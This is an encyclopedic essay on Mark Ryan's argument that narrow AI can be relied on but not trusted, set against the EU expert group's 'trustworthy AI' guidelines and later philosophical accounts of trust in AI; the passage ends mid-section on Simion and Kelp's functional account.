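# Mark Ryan's argument that AI can be relied on but not trusted

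## Trust, reliance and the EU guidelines before 2020

The philosopher Mark Ryan argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020), a paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. He concluded that the European Commission's expert group was wrong to make "trustworthy AI" its goal. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks such as detecting insurance fraud or driving a car. His argument depends on a distinction between trust and reliance that moral philosophers had worked on since the 1980s, and on what the expert group wrote in 2019.

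### Trust and reliance

A person relies on something when she acts on the assumption that it will do a certain thing. She can assume this on any grounds, and the motives of whatever she relies on, if it has any, do not matter. Most philosophers of trust hold that trust is reliance plus a further element, which *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey, calls an "extra factor", but they disagree about what it is.

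Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) shaped the discussion. Baier had looked through the history of moral philosophy for a general account of trust and found only hints. One of her examples is a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. The customers keep buying there, perhaps because they have nowhere else to go. They can count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. They still rely on these people but no longer trust them. In Baier's view, they have lost their reliance on other people's goodwill towards them, which differs from reliance on habit, fear or other motives compatible with ill will. Comedians and blackmailers also depend on how other people will react, but this doesn't mean they trust them.

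A person who depends on another's goodwill is vulnerable to its limits, so Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She then refined this to say that A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. Under this refined definition, kind intentions are not enough. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple to improve it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly meant the paint, because the parents entrusted the babysitter with caring for their child, not with decorating.

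Baier also supplied the test that later writers use to tell trust from reliance. Someone whose reliance fails is disappointed, whereas someone who trusts can be let down or betrayed. Suppose a woman with an early flight sets an alarm clock and also gets a friend to promise to ring at five. If the clock's battery dies in the night, she will be disappointed. If the friend wakes at five, decides that the call is too much bother and goes back to sleep, the friend has betrayed her in a small way. The test concerns which response fits the case, not what people happen to feel, since many people get angry at machines. People, too, can be relied on without being trusted. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and Baier remarks that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down.

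In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust, Carolyn McLeod writes, "Reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust." She mentions some resistance to this view in the literature but treats it as standard. On this view, people who monitor and constrain others, leaving them no room to prove themselves, rely on them but do not trust them, because there is nothing left for the others to betray. This consequence bears on both machines and institutions.

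Richard Holton argued in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) that relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Holton placed the extra element in the attitude of the person who trusts, rather than in the motives of the person trusted. He defined trust as reliance from the "participant stance", P. F. Strawson's idea that people treat one another as fellow participants in a relationship, open to resentment and gratitude, and not as objects to manage. To trust someone is to rely on her while being ready to feel betrayed if she fails. If the extra element lies in the trustor's stance, a person could in principle take that stance towards an AI system, and the question becomes whether she would be making a mistake.

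Zac Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem* (2012), argues that Holton's participant stance does not solve the trickster problem. He instead explains feeling betrayed as the sense that an important relationship has been ruptured, drawing on the norms of friendship, partnership or parenthood. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* goes further, and criticises both Baier and Holton. It argues that we rely on people for practical reasons, such as usefulness, and that trust does not respond to reasons of that sort, so it is puzzling how trust could be a kind of reliance. Ryan and most of the writers he responds to nevertheless keep the "reliance plus" view of trust.

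In *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), Karen Jones kept goodwill as part of trust and added to it. She described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence within some area of dealings, together with the expectation that this person will be "directly and favourably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on her. The friend with the telephone should get out of bed partly because the traveller depends on her. Jones called the attitude affective because this optimism is less like a belief than a way of seeing, which restricts the conclusions that the trustor will draw about what the other is likely to do. She also concluded, 24 years before Ryan's paper, that "trusting is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery", a sentence that Ori Freiman quotes in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022).

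### Three accounts of trust

Ryan sorted this literature into three accounts. The labels are convenient, though not every author sits comfortably under one of them.

On the rational account, trust is a calculated prediction that the trustee will perform, and the trustee's motive does not matter. The traveller trusts her friend because the friend is always up by five. The political scientist Russell Hardin (2002), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, is a well-known proponent of trust as calculation, but he fits this definition imperfectly because the trustee's motive matters in his view, though it is a self-interested one. On his "encapsulated interest" view, I trust you because I think you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. A lift that has worked every day for ten years satisfies the bare predictive version but not Hardin's, because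 it has no interest in keeping its passengers.

In Baier and Jones's affective account of trust, the trustor expects the trustee to act out of goodwill towards her. For example, a friend rings a traveller because she cares whether the traveller catches the plane.

On the normative account, the trustor expects the trustee to do what she ought to do, and holds her open to blame if she does not. The friend's promise settles what the traveller may demand of her, whether or not she feels any warmth. Ryan lists Onora O'Neill, Thomas Simpson and Margaret Urban Walker, whose *Moral Repair* (2006) he cites, as proponents. Katherine Hawley holds a similar view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she denied that motives or goodwill distinguish trust from reliance. For her, to trust someone is to take them to have a commitment and to rely on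 them to meet it. Kant had made his neighbours no promises, so Hawley can explain their case without asking how he felt about them.

A person can hold all three kinds of expectation at once, and Ryan grants that the accounts are not mutually exclusive. But they differ on whether a person can trust something that performs predictably and has neither feelings nor obligations.

The expert group chose the word "trustworthy", and trustworthiness is different from trust. Trust is an attitude that someone takes, while trustworthiness is being worthy of that attitude, whether or not anyone takes it. O'Neill points out that deceivers attract trust and that honest people sometimes fail to get it, so neither trust nor trustworthiness is enough evidence of the other. High public trust in AI would therefore not show that AI merits it, and all of that trust is misplaced if AI is the wrong kind of thing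 to trust.

### What the expert group wrote

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 as an independent body. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it had to deliver both ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. It had 52 members, only a few of them ethicists. The group published a first draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019.

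According to the summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, trustworthy AI has three components. It should be lawful, which means that it respects all applicable laws and regulations. It should be ethical, in that it respects ethical principles and values. And it should be robust, both technically and with regard to its social environment. The group spelled these out in seven requirements:

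- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone is in a position to supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: those in charge protect personal data, look after its quality and control access to it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and can get an explanation of its decisions suited to them.
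- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible and involve the people affected.
- Societal and environmental well-being: systems benefit all human beings, including future generations, and are sustainable.
- Accountability: auditors can assess the algorithms, data and design, and people who suffer harm have access to redress.

Ryan would replace trustworthiness with reliability, which is already one item within one of the guidelines' seven requirements. The group plainly meant something wider than reliability by "trustworthiness". Several requirements, most clearly accountability, place demands on people and organisations at least as much as on software, and none requires a system to have a motive.

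The Guidelines are voluntary and created no new legal duties for developers, although the EU later used the term in its legislation. The group attached an assessment list to help organisations check themselves against the requirements, and tested it with volunteers between June and December 2019. In July 2020 it issued a revised version as a self-assessment checklist for those who develop or deploy AI systems.

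The group described the object of trust in more than one way. On page 5 it wrote of the trustworthiness of "the AI system itself" and of all actors and processes in the system's "socio-technical context" throughout its life cycle, meaning the people, organisations and procedures around it. When Ryan quotes the second part, he adds the technology to the actors and processes in brackets. This does not attribute a new claim to the group, which had named the technology separately. In the glossary the group conceded that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, yet the definition of trust it adopted there includes beliefs about the other party's benevolence. In the conclusion, on page 35, the group wrote of trust in the technology, including the people behind it.

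Page 5 of the guidelines names the system, alongside the people, as something that should be trustworthy. Much of the text, including the seven requirements, supports a more charitable reading, in which "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for software, firms, auditors and laws that together deserve public confidence. The glossary makes the wording on page 5 harder to defend, because it includes benevolence in its definition of trust. Benevolence is a motive, and a developer could satisfy all seven requirements without making the system benevolent. If the group had defined trust purely in terms of prediction, it would have avoided the objection that software cannot meet its standard of trust.

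### Objections before Ryan

The earliest of the well-known objections predates even the draft. On 13 November 2018, in *AI & Global Governance*, a blog post for the United Nations University, Joanna Bryson (2018) gave two arguments under the heading "No One Should Trust AI". The first starts from a definition of trust as a relationship between peers in which one party, without knowing for certain what the other will do, believes the other's promises. Bryson argued that AI is a set of techniques for developing software, that its only peers are other such techniques, and that because these do not trust, no one can trust AI. This argument depends on what "peers" means. Baier discusses a reader's example of a parent who trusts a child to post an important letter, although the child is not the parent's equal in knowledge, power or responsibility. If Bryson means only that both parties must be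 agents, the argument is more plausible, but it then depends on agency rather than equality.

Her second argument is practical, and stronger. Nobody should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that others can find out how likely it is to do its task and who is at fault when it fails. Some reply that AI is too complex or too autonomous for that. Bryson answered that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the people who run them learn, act on their own and have brains far harder to inspect than any program. Records of who did what, and why, make this possible. Her example was the driverless car. She wrote that after every fatality, the world had known within a week what the car perceived and why it acted as it did. There had been very few such deaths by 2018, and Bryson admitted that not all AI is built to the standard of cars.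 She therefore wanted developers to keep logs, document their tests and carry liability unless they could prove due diligence. She also opposed legal personhood for AI, which would be "the ultimate shell company". She summarized her view by saying that accountability gives certain knowledge of who is at fault, "and trust isn't needed". This agrees with the encyclopedia's remark about monitoring. Her argument shows that trust in AI would be unnecessary under good regulation, not that it is impossible, and where the logs and the liability are missing, it gives users only a reason to demand them.

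The most quoted attack came from one of the group's 52 members, Thomas Metzinger, a professor of philosophy at Mainz, in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), an article for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. In the extract that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *Expert commentary*, he called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. In support, he said that an untrustworthy corporation or government that owns good, robust AI will behave unethically more effectively. His example shows that technical quality does not make the result deserve trust. It does not quite apply to the Guidelines, since the group required AI to be lawful and ethical as well as robust, and a system used unethically by such an owner would not meet those requirements.

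Metzinger also had a political complaint, which Freiman is right to separate from the conceptual one. He held that the talk of trustworthy AI was a story about developing future markets, with ethical debate as decoration for an investment strategy. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reported his disappointment that the final text set no "red lines", or uses of AI to be ruled out entirely. Gry Hasselbalch, also a member of the group, and Søe similarly argued in September 2019 that calls for trust in AI serve businesses and states that want society to accept what they do behind the scenes without questioning it. These charges may well be true, but they would apply equally to a campaign for "reliable AI" run by the same people for the same purposes. Metzinger still called the document the best text in the world on the subject, though a compromise he was not proud of.

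Margit Sutrop's *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) gave the objection its fullest philosophical form before Ryan. She complained that the expert group never explained what trust is or how to build and maintain it, ignored the distinction between trust and reliance, and did not make clear how it had chosen its values or what should happen when they conflict. According to Freiman, she holds that trust involves communication in both directions. The trustee expresses competence, goodwill and commitment to what the other expects, and the trustor wants the trustee to prove worthy. Reliance, in her view, runs one way only, and it is the right word for our attitude to AI designed for specific tasks. Sutrop allowed two exceptions: human-like AI, if it ever exists, and cases where "trust in AI" means trust in the individuals and institutions behind it. With the second exception she accepted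 much of what the group had written about actors and processes. Her remaining disagreement with its account of who or what should be trustworthy is over the phrase "the AI system itself" on page 5.

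## Ryan's argument of 2020, step by step

Ryan takes much the same position as Sutrop and argues for it at greater length. He has no quarrel with trusting developers or the organisations that use AI, but he calls the expert group's inclusion of the technology itself a far more radical claim. Put in order, his argument runs as follows:

1. Only something that people can properly trust can be trustworthy.
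2. Trust involves confidence in the trustee, belief in its competence and vulnerability to what it does. It also requires that the trustee could betray the trustor, and that it acts from goodwill or from a normative commitment to her.
3. The rational account leaves out betrayal and motive, so it describes reliance and not trust.
4. Narrow AI feels nothing, so it cannot act from goodwill.
5. Narrow AI cannot bear moral responsibility, so it cannot have a normative commitment to anyone, and it cannot betray anyone.
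6. Therefore people can rely on narrow AI but cannot properly trust it, and it cannot be trustworthy.

The word "properly" is not Ryan's. Without it the argument fails, because people can and do trust things that do not merit it.

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) find the same strategy in several other writers on AI. They also point out that neither Ryan nor these writers call AI untrustworthy. A person who wishes us harm is untrustworthy, but on Ryan's view neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to a fraud-detection program. Ryan quotes Jones's remark that various forms of relying lie between trust and distrust.

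### The five components

Ryan divides trust into five components and uses a table to show which of them each account of trust requires. Here A is the trustor, B is the trustee, and X is what A counts on B to do. The last column adds his verdict on AI.

| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has confidence that B will do X | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
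| A believes B is competent to do X | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to B's actions | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| B may betray A | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| B's motive | Does not matter | Goodwill towards A | Normative commitment to the relationship with A | No |

Ryan separates confidence from competence with the example of a friend who promises to climb Mount Everest with him. If the friend always announces ludicrous goals and never follows through, Ryan has no confidence in him and so cannot trust him to do it. Even if the friend's enthusiasm wins Ryan over, the friend still lacks competence because he is physically unfit for the climb.

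Ryan grants AI both components because he thinks any shortfall is temporary. He cites a survey in which half of 1,000 Americans were fearful about AI, and another from 2018 in which 37% of 979 technology experts and others thought it would not leave people better off, but he notes that people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. He thinks shortfalls in competence can likewise be fixed by engineering, and points to the progress of chess programs since the early 1990s. He makes an exception for moral competence, which he takes up when he discusses motives.

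Vulnerability is the easiest condition to grant. Passengers are physically vulnerable to a self-driving car, and bank customers are financially vulnerable to the software that assesses them. Ryan adds that people who never chose to delegate anything to AI are vulnerable as well. He is right, but these people need not trust the system or even know about it, so their vulnerability does little to show that AI can be trusted.

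Ryan distinguishes trust from reliance by whether betrayal is possible. If a computer that usually works will not turn on, a lift is out of order, or a dog left alone in the house tears up the couch, he thinks the owner or passenger can be justly disappointed but not betrayed.

A person can also be reliable without being trustworthy. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women know this. They may consider him reliable, since he has done nothing inappropriate to them, but they do not consider him trustworthy, and if he behaved badly they would feel disappointed rather than betrayed. The rational account, which considers only his record, implies that they can trust him, and Ryan counts this against the account. The example shows that motive matters to people, but it depends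 on the women knowing the employer's motive. A new employee who mistook his caution for respect would trust him, and he could betray her.

Ryan's other main example comes from Herman Tavani, who imagines owning an autonomous car with a chauffeur-like robot, "Johnny-Bot", at the wheel to reassure him. When his wife needs to get to hospital quickly, he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take over the car by force. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it unable to do anything else. Ryan concludes that Tavani had misplaced his trust, and that only full moral agents can betray anyone. Tavani is more cautious, saying that he might have placed "a degree or level of trust" in the robot that was unwarranted, which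 leaves open the possibility that a lower level was warranted.

For this component, Ryan writes that A "may feel betrayed", but since Tavani did feel let down, Ryan must mean, as Baier did, that the feeling would be appropriate. Whether it is appropriate depends on what the trustee is and why it acted. The betrayal and motive requirements are therefore not really separate, because anything that cannot have the right kind of motive fails both.

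Ryan's argument also requires betrayal and motive to be strictly necessary for trust, but he describes the five components as matters of degree and writes that trust must contain "many" of them. By his own count AI has three, which someone could reasonably call many.

### The three verdicts

Ryan draws heavily on O'Neill to argue against the rational account. People judge reliability by past performance, and competent people with the same evidence should reach the same judgement, but nobody expects the same agreement about whom to trust. People also trust those with poor records, as when they make peace treaties or grant amnesties to those who have broken their trust before. Ryan infers that an account based on predictions from past behaviour describes reliance rather than trust, and that people can only rely on AI because it satisfies only this account.

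The peace treaty is a weak example for this purpose. A negotiator deciding whether an old enemy will keep its word can consider inspections and what the enemy now stands to lose, as well as its history. This is still prediction, and Ryan's definition of the rational account as weighing up pros and cons allows for it. It is also not obvious that enemies who sign a treaty expect goodwill from each other.

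The affective account also requires goodwill. In Ryan's version, goodwill need not be the trustee's only motive, but it should be the main one. Ryan wants his friend to keep his secret because the friend cares about him, and his partner to stay faithful because of the hurt infidelity would cause, not because she is worried about finding somewhere else to live. He allows that engineers may give AI motivational states and program it to imitate emotional reactions. But he holds that AI does not consciously feel anything, and he argues, following Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, that it is hard to see how anything could matter to an agent without feelings. He offers little argument that AI lacks feelings, but few readers would need one for the systems he has in mind, such as those that predict disease or detect insurance fraud.

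On the normative account, a trustee must understand what others expect of it and judge whether to comply. If a friend told Ryan in confidence that he was holding a kidnapped politician in his basement, Ryan would be justified in breaching the friend's trust by going to the police. A trustee must be able to make that sort of judgement and be open to blame for it. Ryan holds that AI cannot be responsible in this way, and most of his discussion is about who is responsible instead.

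### The responsibility gap

Ryan is arguing here against Andreas Matthias, who claimed in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can justly bear responsibility for some actions of learning machines. Matthias starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, so an agent must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. This works well enough for ordinary machines. The operating manual specifies how the machine will behave and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, who is then responsible for what happens in normal use. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

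This arrangement fails when a machine learns, because the machine changes its own rules while in use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores images of terrain and records how hard each stretch was to cross, uses this information to choose a route, and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can point out that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on experience it acquired on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the manufacturer could not have removed them all in advance. Matthias thought that society would not give such machines up, and that it therefore had to find a way to deal with the gap in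 its morals and laws.

Ryan replies that someone has to be responsible when AI causes harm, and that it should be those who develop, deploy and use it. Any company that puts a product on the market has a duty to ensure that it does not hurt people, and making the product more autonomous does not remove that duty. If a highly automated car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to deny responsibility. Ryan answers the objection that this would slow progress by saying that if responsibility makes companies more cautious, that would be a good thing. He adds that car makers were already accepting this responsibility.

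This is a good case for making companies liable, but it does not quite answer Matthias's point. Matthias asked whether it is just to blame people for particular actions they could not have predicted or controlled. He accepted in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the product without proper warnings, but he treated that as a separate question. He also gave a case in which society blames no one. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society collectively bears the cost. Ryan therefore needs to show that someone must be responsible, but he mostly argues that holding companies responsible has good effects.

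Ryan gives his disagreement with Matthias about responsibility a lot of space, but it matters less to his conclusion about trust than that suggests. Matthias does not propose to blame the machine either. Both could be right that AI cannot bear responsibility, regardless of who does. But Ryan's reasons for holding companies responsible do not show that AI could never share the responsibility, since two parties can be to blame for the same harm. He needs the claim that AI is not a moral agent to rule that out, and he mostly takes this claim as given.

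### Quasi-trust, eBay and the airline

Ryan also considers two attempts to apply a weaker notion of trust to AI. Mark Coeckelbergh concedes that robots do not meet the usual criteria for trust, but suggests that they can still support "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust" if they appear to us as something like social partners. The other work of his that Ryan cites, *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), concerns the moral significance of how artificial agents appear and perform. On Ryan's reading, this means that only the trustor's belief counts. He replies that people can say they trust an artefact, but that their trust is then misplaced, and that it may deceive them about what AI can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies behind it.

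Ryan is wrong to add that quasi-trust fits only the rational account. Coeckelbergh was arguing against the picture of trust as calculation, and thought that trust is usually present in social relations before anyone deliberates about it. Ryan's main reply still holds, because something can appear trustworthy without being so. Sweeney (2023), who discusses the same proposal, presents evidence that people can take an attitude of trust towards social robots, but argues that this trust, unlike trust in humans, must rest on an independent judgement of the product's reliability. Her position is close to Ryan's, except that she still calls this attitude trust.

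The other attempt, by Jeff Buechner and Tavani, starts from Walker's idea of "diffuse, default" trust. This is the kind people have in a city or a hospital, where they count on strangers to behave as people usually do there, without having anyone particular in mind. Buechner and Tavani extend the idea to networks that contain software agents and robots as well as people. One of their examples is an eBay auction, which involves technical support staff, financial advisers and developers whom the bidder will never meet.

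In Ryan's eBay case, users trust the company, or the people who work there, to prevent scams and deal properly with those who cheat. They rely on the website to function and on the algorithms to show them related products. If an algorithm harms a user, the people who failed to put adequate safeguards in place, rather than the algorithm, have breached her trust.

He then uses another of their examples against them. A passenger who gets bad service on a flight may resent the airline without resenting any individual employee. Ryan takes this to show that trusting an organisation means trusting the whole and not its parts, so trusting a company that uses AI does not mean trusting the AI. He is right about that, but the example cannot show that AI cannot be trusted, because the same reasoning applies to the cabin crew, whom passengers can obviously trust. To show that passengers can trust the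 crew but not the AI, Ryan has to return to his argument about motives and responsibility.

Ryan ends by proposing that people replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", or drop the phrase altogether, and that the field work harder to ensure that the organisations using AI, and the individuals in them, are trustworthy. The second proposal is essential because a system that discriminates against the same group every time is perfectly reliable, and only a demand on the organisation can rule it out. Ryan thinks the present wording undermines the value of trust between people, encourages anthropomorphism and diverts responsibility from developers, but he gives no direct evidence for these predictions.

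### Testing the argument

The document does make the claim Ryan attacks, despite his bracketed insertion, but he is less fair about how much of the document depends on it. By his own summary, the group wanted people to be able to trust three things, and the technology is only one of them. He has no objection to the other two, yet he recommends abandoning the whole "trustworthy AI" paradigm.

Ryan's charge that the wording diverts responsibility is also awkward because he cites the Guidelines in support when he argues that companies must answer for their systems. He quotes their requirement for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability before and after deployment, and refers to them again when he assigns responsibility to governments, research institutions and AI practitioners. So the phrase "trustworthy AI" at most gives a misleading impression of a document that puts responsibility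 where Ryan wants it.

Ryan objects that trust can be betrayed, whereas the rational account has no place for betrayal. A defender of the account will simply deny that trust must be open to betrayal, so Ryan may have ruled out the account by definition rather than refuted it. Zanotti and colleagues illustrate the difficulty for the rational account with the example of a laptop battery, whose owner can estimate from its age, condition and last charge whether it will last. If trusting a person is the same sort of estimate, it is hard to see how trust differs from reliance. This is a problem only for someone who already thinks that they must differ, and everyday speech does not settle the matter because, as Zanotti and colleagues also observe, people say that they trust their scales and rely on their cardiologist.

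The example of the sexist employer who behaves well only for fear of the law gives Ryan some independent support, because it shows a real difference between two attitudes. It does not help him against Hardin, whose view requires a motive that this employer lacks. Ryan has shown that merely predicting what someone will do leaves out something people care about. Whether to reserve the word "trust" for it is partly a decision about usage. Ryan does not need to settle that question to argue against the expert group, because the group included benevolence in its own definition of trust.

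A more serious problem is that Ryan states the motive component in terms of what A *thinks* about B's reasons, and A can be wrong. Someone who believes that a care robot is fond of her meets the condition even though the robot feels nothing, so on Ryan's definition she trusts it. He can hardly deny this, because he calls such trust misplaced, and misplaced trust is still trust. AI's lack of feeling therefore shows that people would be mistaken to trust it, not that they cannot. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) treats what trust is, what trustworthiness is and when trust is warranted as separate questions. Ryan conflates them in the phrase "the capacity to be trusted".

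The argument is easy to repair. If trustworthiness requires the trustee actually to have goodwill or a normative commitment, the trustor's beliefs no longer matter, and the premises about AI imply that narrow AI cannot be trustworthy. That conclusion is enough for Ryan's dispute with the expert group, but it does not show that nobody can trust AI.

Ryan's treatment of organisations suggests that his argument depends very little on goodwill. He reports two views of trust in a company. On one, people trust the company as an entity with commitments of its own, and on the other they are really trusting all the individuals in it. The second view would let him keep the requirement of feeling, since employees have feelings. But his reply about the airline works only if people can trust the airline as a whole, and an airline has no conscious feelings. If its commitment to passengers is enough, a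 trustee does not need feelings. His example of the dog suggests that having feelings is not enough to be trusted either. Dogs have feelings, and many owners would say that their dog is fond of them, yet Ryan denies that the owner trusts the dog.

If feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient, Ryan's argument depends on the normative account, and on responsibility in particular. Some philosophers would welcome this. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion hold that goodwill can enhance trustworthiness but is not required for it. Ryan's most intuitive point, that AI does not care about us, is then not what rules out trusting it. Passengers can hold an airline to its commitments, demand an explanation and claim compensation, but they cannot do this with its booking software. Ryan is right about this difference for the software of 2020, but it is a separate objection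 from the one about feelings. His paper would have been stronger if he had built it around the difference between the airline and its software.

Ryan's argument concerns narrow AI. He set general AI aside because it was speculative and because the Guidelines were not about it, so he did not try to show that no machine could ever be trustworthy. It is unclear how far his argument covers the general-purpose assistants that came later. Andrea Pedeferri, who summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2021, suggested reading its answer as "not yet", because developers might one day build a conscious AI, but acknowledged that such a system would not necessarily be a moral agent. The dog example suggests that Ryan would not count consciousness as enough. The system would also have to understand what it owed people and be answerable to them when it failed.

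## Accounts on which an AI system can be trustworthy, 2020 to 2026

Ryan's critics mostly agree with him that AI systems do not feel goodwill or bear blame. They reject his claim that trust requires the trusted party to be capable of either, and they propose definitions that software could satisfy. Such a definition must count some AI systems as trustworthy and still distinguish trust from reliance. Otherwise Ryan can reply that his critics are only describing reliance, which he already allows.

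### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, reached Ryan's conclusion for medicine in the same year, and used two cases to distinguish trust from reliance. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave her house at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and he relies on her doing so again so that he can burgle it. Brendan, who is chronically ill, takes a new pain to Dr Smith, who has treated him for 15 years, confident that she will help. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. Hatherley attributes this difference to Dr Smith's motives and her obligations to her patient, and argues that AI has neither. If a system misses a disease and the patient dies, people look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital for someone to blame. Hatherley also quotes Hardin, who wrote that he would not,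 in the usual sense, trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one built to discover and serve his interests.

He argues that if AI comes to outperform doctors at diagnosis and choosing treatment, doctors will have a duty to defer to it. He worries that patients will lose out, because they will then depend on something that cannot have the relationship with them that a doctor has.

According to *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò distinguish trust from reliance by holding that a person has "simple trust" in a system when she relies on it without updating her beliefs about whether it merits her reliance. The survey gives the example of a doctor who starts using a program that recommends treatments. At first she checks its accuracy. After enough good results she considers it reliable, and when she eventually stops checking, she trusts it. Simple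 trust is a fact about the doctor, and she can have it without judging the program trustworthy. If she also judges it trustworthy, she has what Ferrario, Loi and Viganò call "paradigmatic trust".

Ryan and those who agree with him already accept that close monitoring rules out trust. But someone who stops monitoring does not necessarily start to trust, and the survey asks why reliance should need constant monitoring at all. Suppose that Stan, the thief in Hatherley's example, is satisfied after a month and stops watching the house. He now relies on Jane without monitoring her, so by this definition he trusts her, yet she owes him nothing, and he would have no complaint if she stayed at home with a cold. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò can accept this result, because they never meant simple trust to carry moral weight. Their account then distinguishes checked from unchecked reliance, a distinction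 Ryan could adopt without changing his argument.

People also stop checking AI output for reasons other than confidence in it. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) cites a study by Lebovitz and colleagues, who observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. The radiologists in only one department worked out how the tool's reading related to their own. They could scroll through adjacent slices of a chest CT scan and compare earlier images, whereas radiologists reading a single X-ray of a hand had almost nothing to check the output against. Radiologists in the other two departments either accepted the output without scrutiny or dismissed it. Someone who accepts a result because she has no way to check it is relying on it without monitoring it, but it would be odd to call this trust.

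Hanhart and Zohar nevertheless adopt the definition, and conclude that medical schools should not teach trust in AI, even "calibrated" trust. If trusting means relaxing the checks, doctors should rely on a system's output while continuing to ask whether it holds for the patient in front of them. Their main case is software that screens images of the retina for diabetic eye disease. On the usual measure of how well such software separates the sick from the healthy, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, current systems score about 0.96 to 0.97 in real clinics. That score describes performance across a population, so a doctor cannot infer from it whether the software has classified a particular patient correctly. A widely used sepsis predictor, which does not use images, scored 0.63 when outsiders tested it and missed 67 percent of septic patients. A model's errors, unlike a tired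 radiologist's, tend to affect whole groups of patients in every hospital that uses it. This pattern also weakens Hatherley's assumption that doctors ought to defer to whatever system performs better on average.

In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2025, Ferrario gives up the search for an extra factor that turns reliance into trust. He points out that philosophers have not agreed on one even for people, so anyone who applies a particular account to machines must defend that choice. In his view, reliance is the basic relation, and trust is a quantity that belongs to it. Anyone who relies on a system trusts it to some degree, and that degree measures how efficient her reliance is, given the effort she puts into monitoring and what she expects to gain. Reliance should be appropriate, efficient and based on what the system can actually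 do. In decision-making, researchers can measure whether it is appropriate by how well the person and the AI perform together. Researchers can test all of this, and Ferrario hopes that his approach will bring some order to experiments on trust in AI, which have so far produced no consistent body of evidence.

This account has a serious drawback for Ryan's question. If all reliance involves trust, Stan trusted Jane from the first Monday, and the women who relied on their sexist employer's fear of the law trusted him. Ferrario's measure is useful, but it doesn't capture the trust that Baier's customers lost when someone poisoned the food in their shop. He comes close to conceding this when he writes that trust may have to "pass the torch to reliance" in dealings with AI, which is much the same as what Ryan wanted.

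### Obligations that come from functions

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp try to keep the moral side of trustworthiness without requiring a mind. Their 2023 account defines trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, which comes in degrees. Someone is maximally trustworthy to do a certain thing if she has the strongest possible disposition to meet her obligations to do it. We call her trustworthy without qualification if she comes close enough to that maximum, across the tasks that matter in the conversation, to pass a threshold set by the context. A babysitter and a doctor therefore have to meet different obligations to count as trustworthy.

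An AI system makes no promises, so its obligations have to come from somewhere else. Simion and Kelp derive them from its functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood, and there is therefore a way in which it ought to work. Artefacts can have functions of two kinds:

- A design function comes from the intentions of the designer. A knife is for cutting because its maker meant it to cut.
- An etiological function comes from a history of success. Earlier knives cut, this benefited the people who used them, and the benefit helps to explain why there are still knives.

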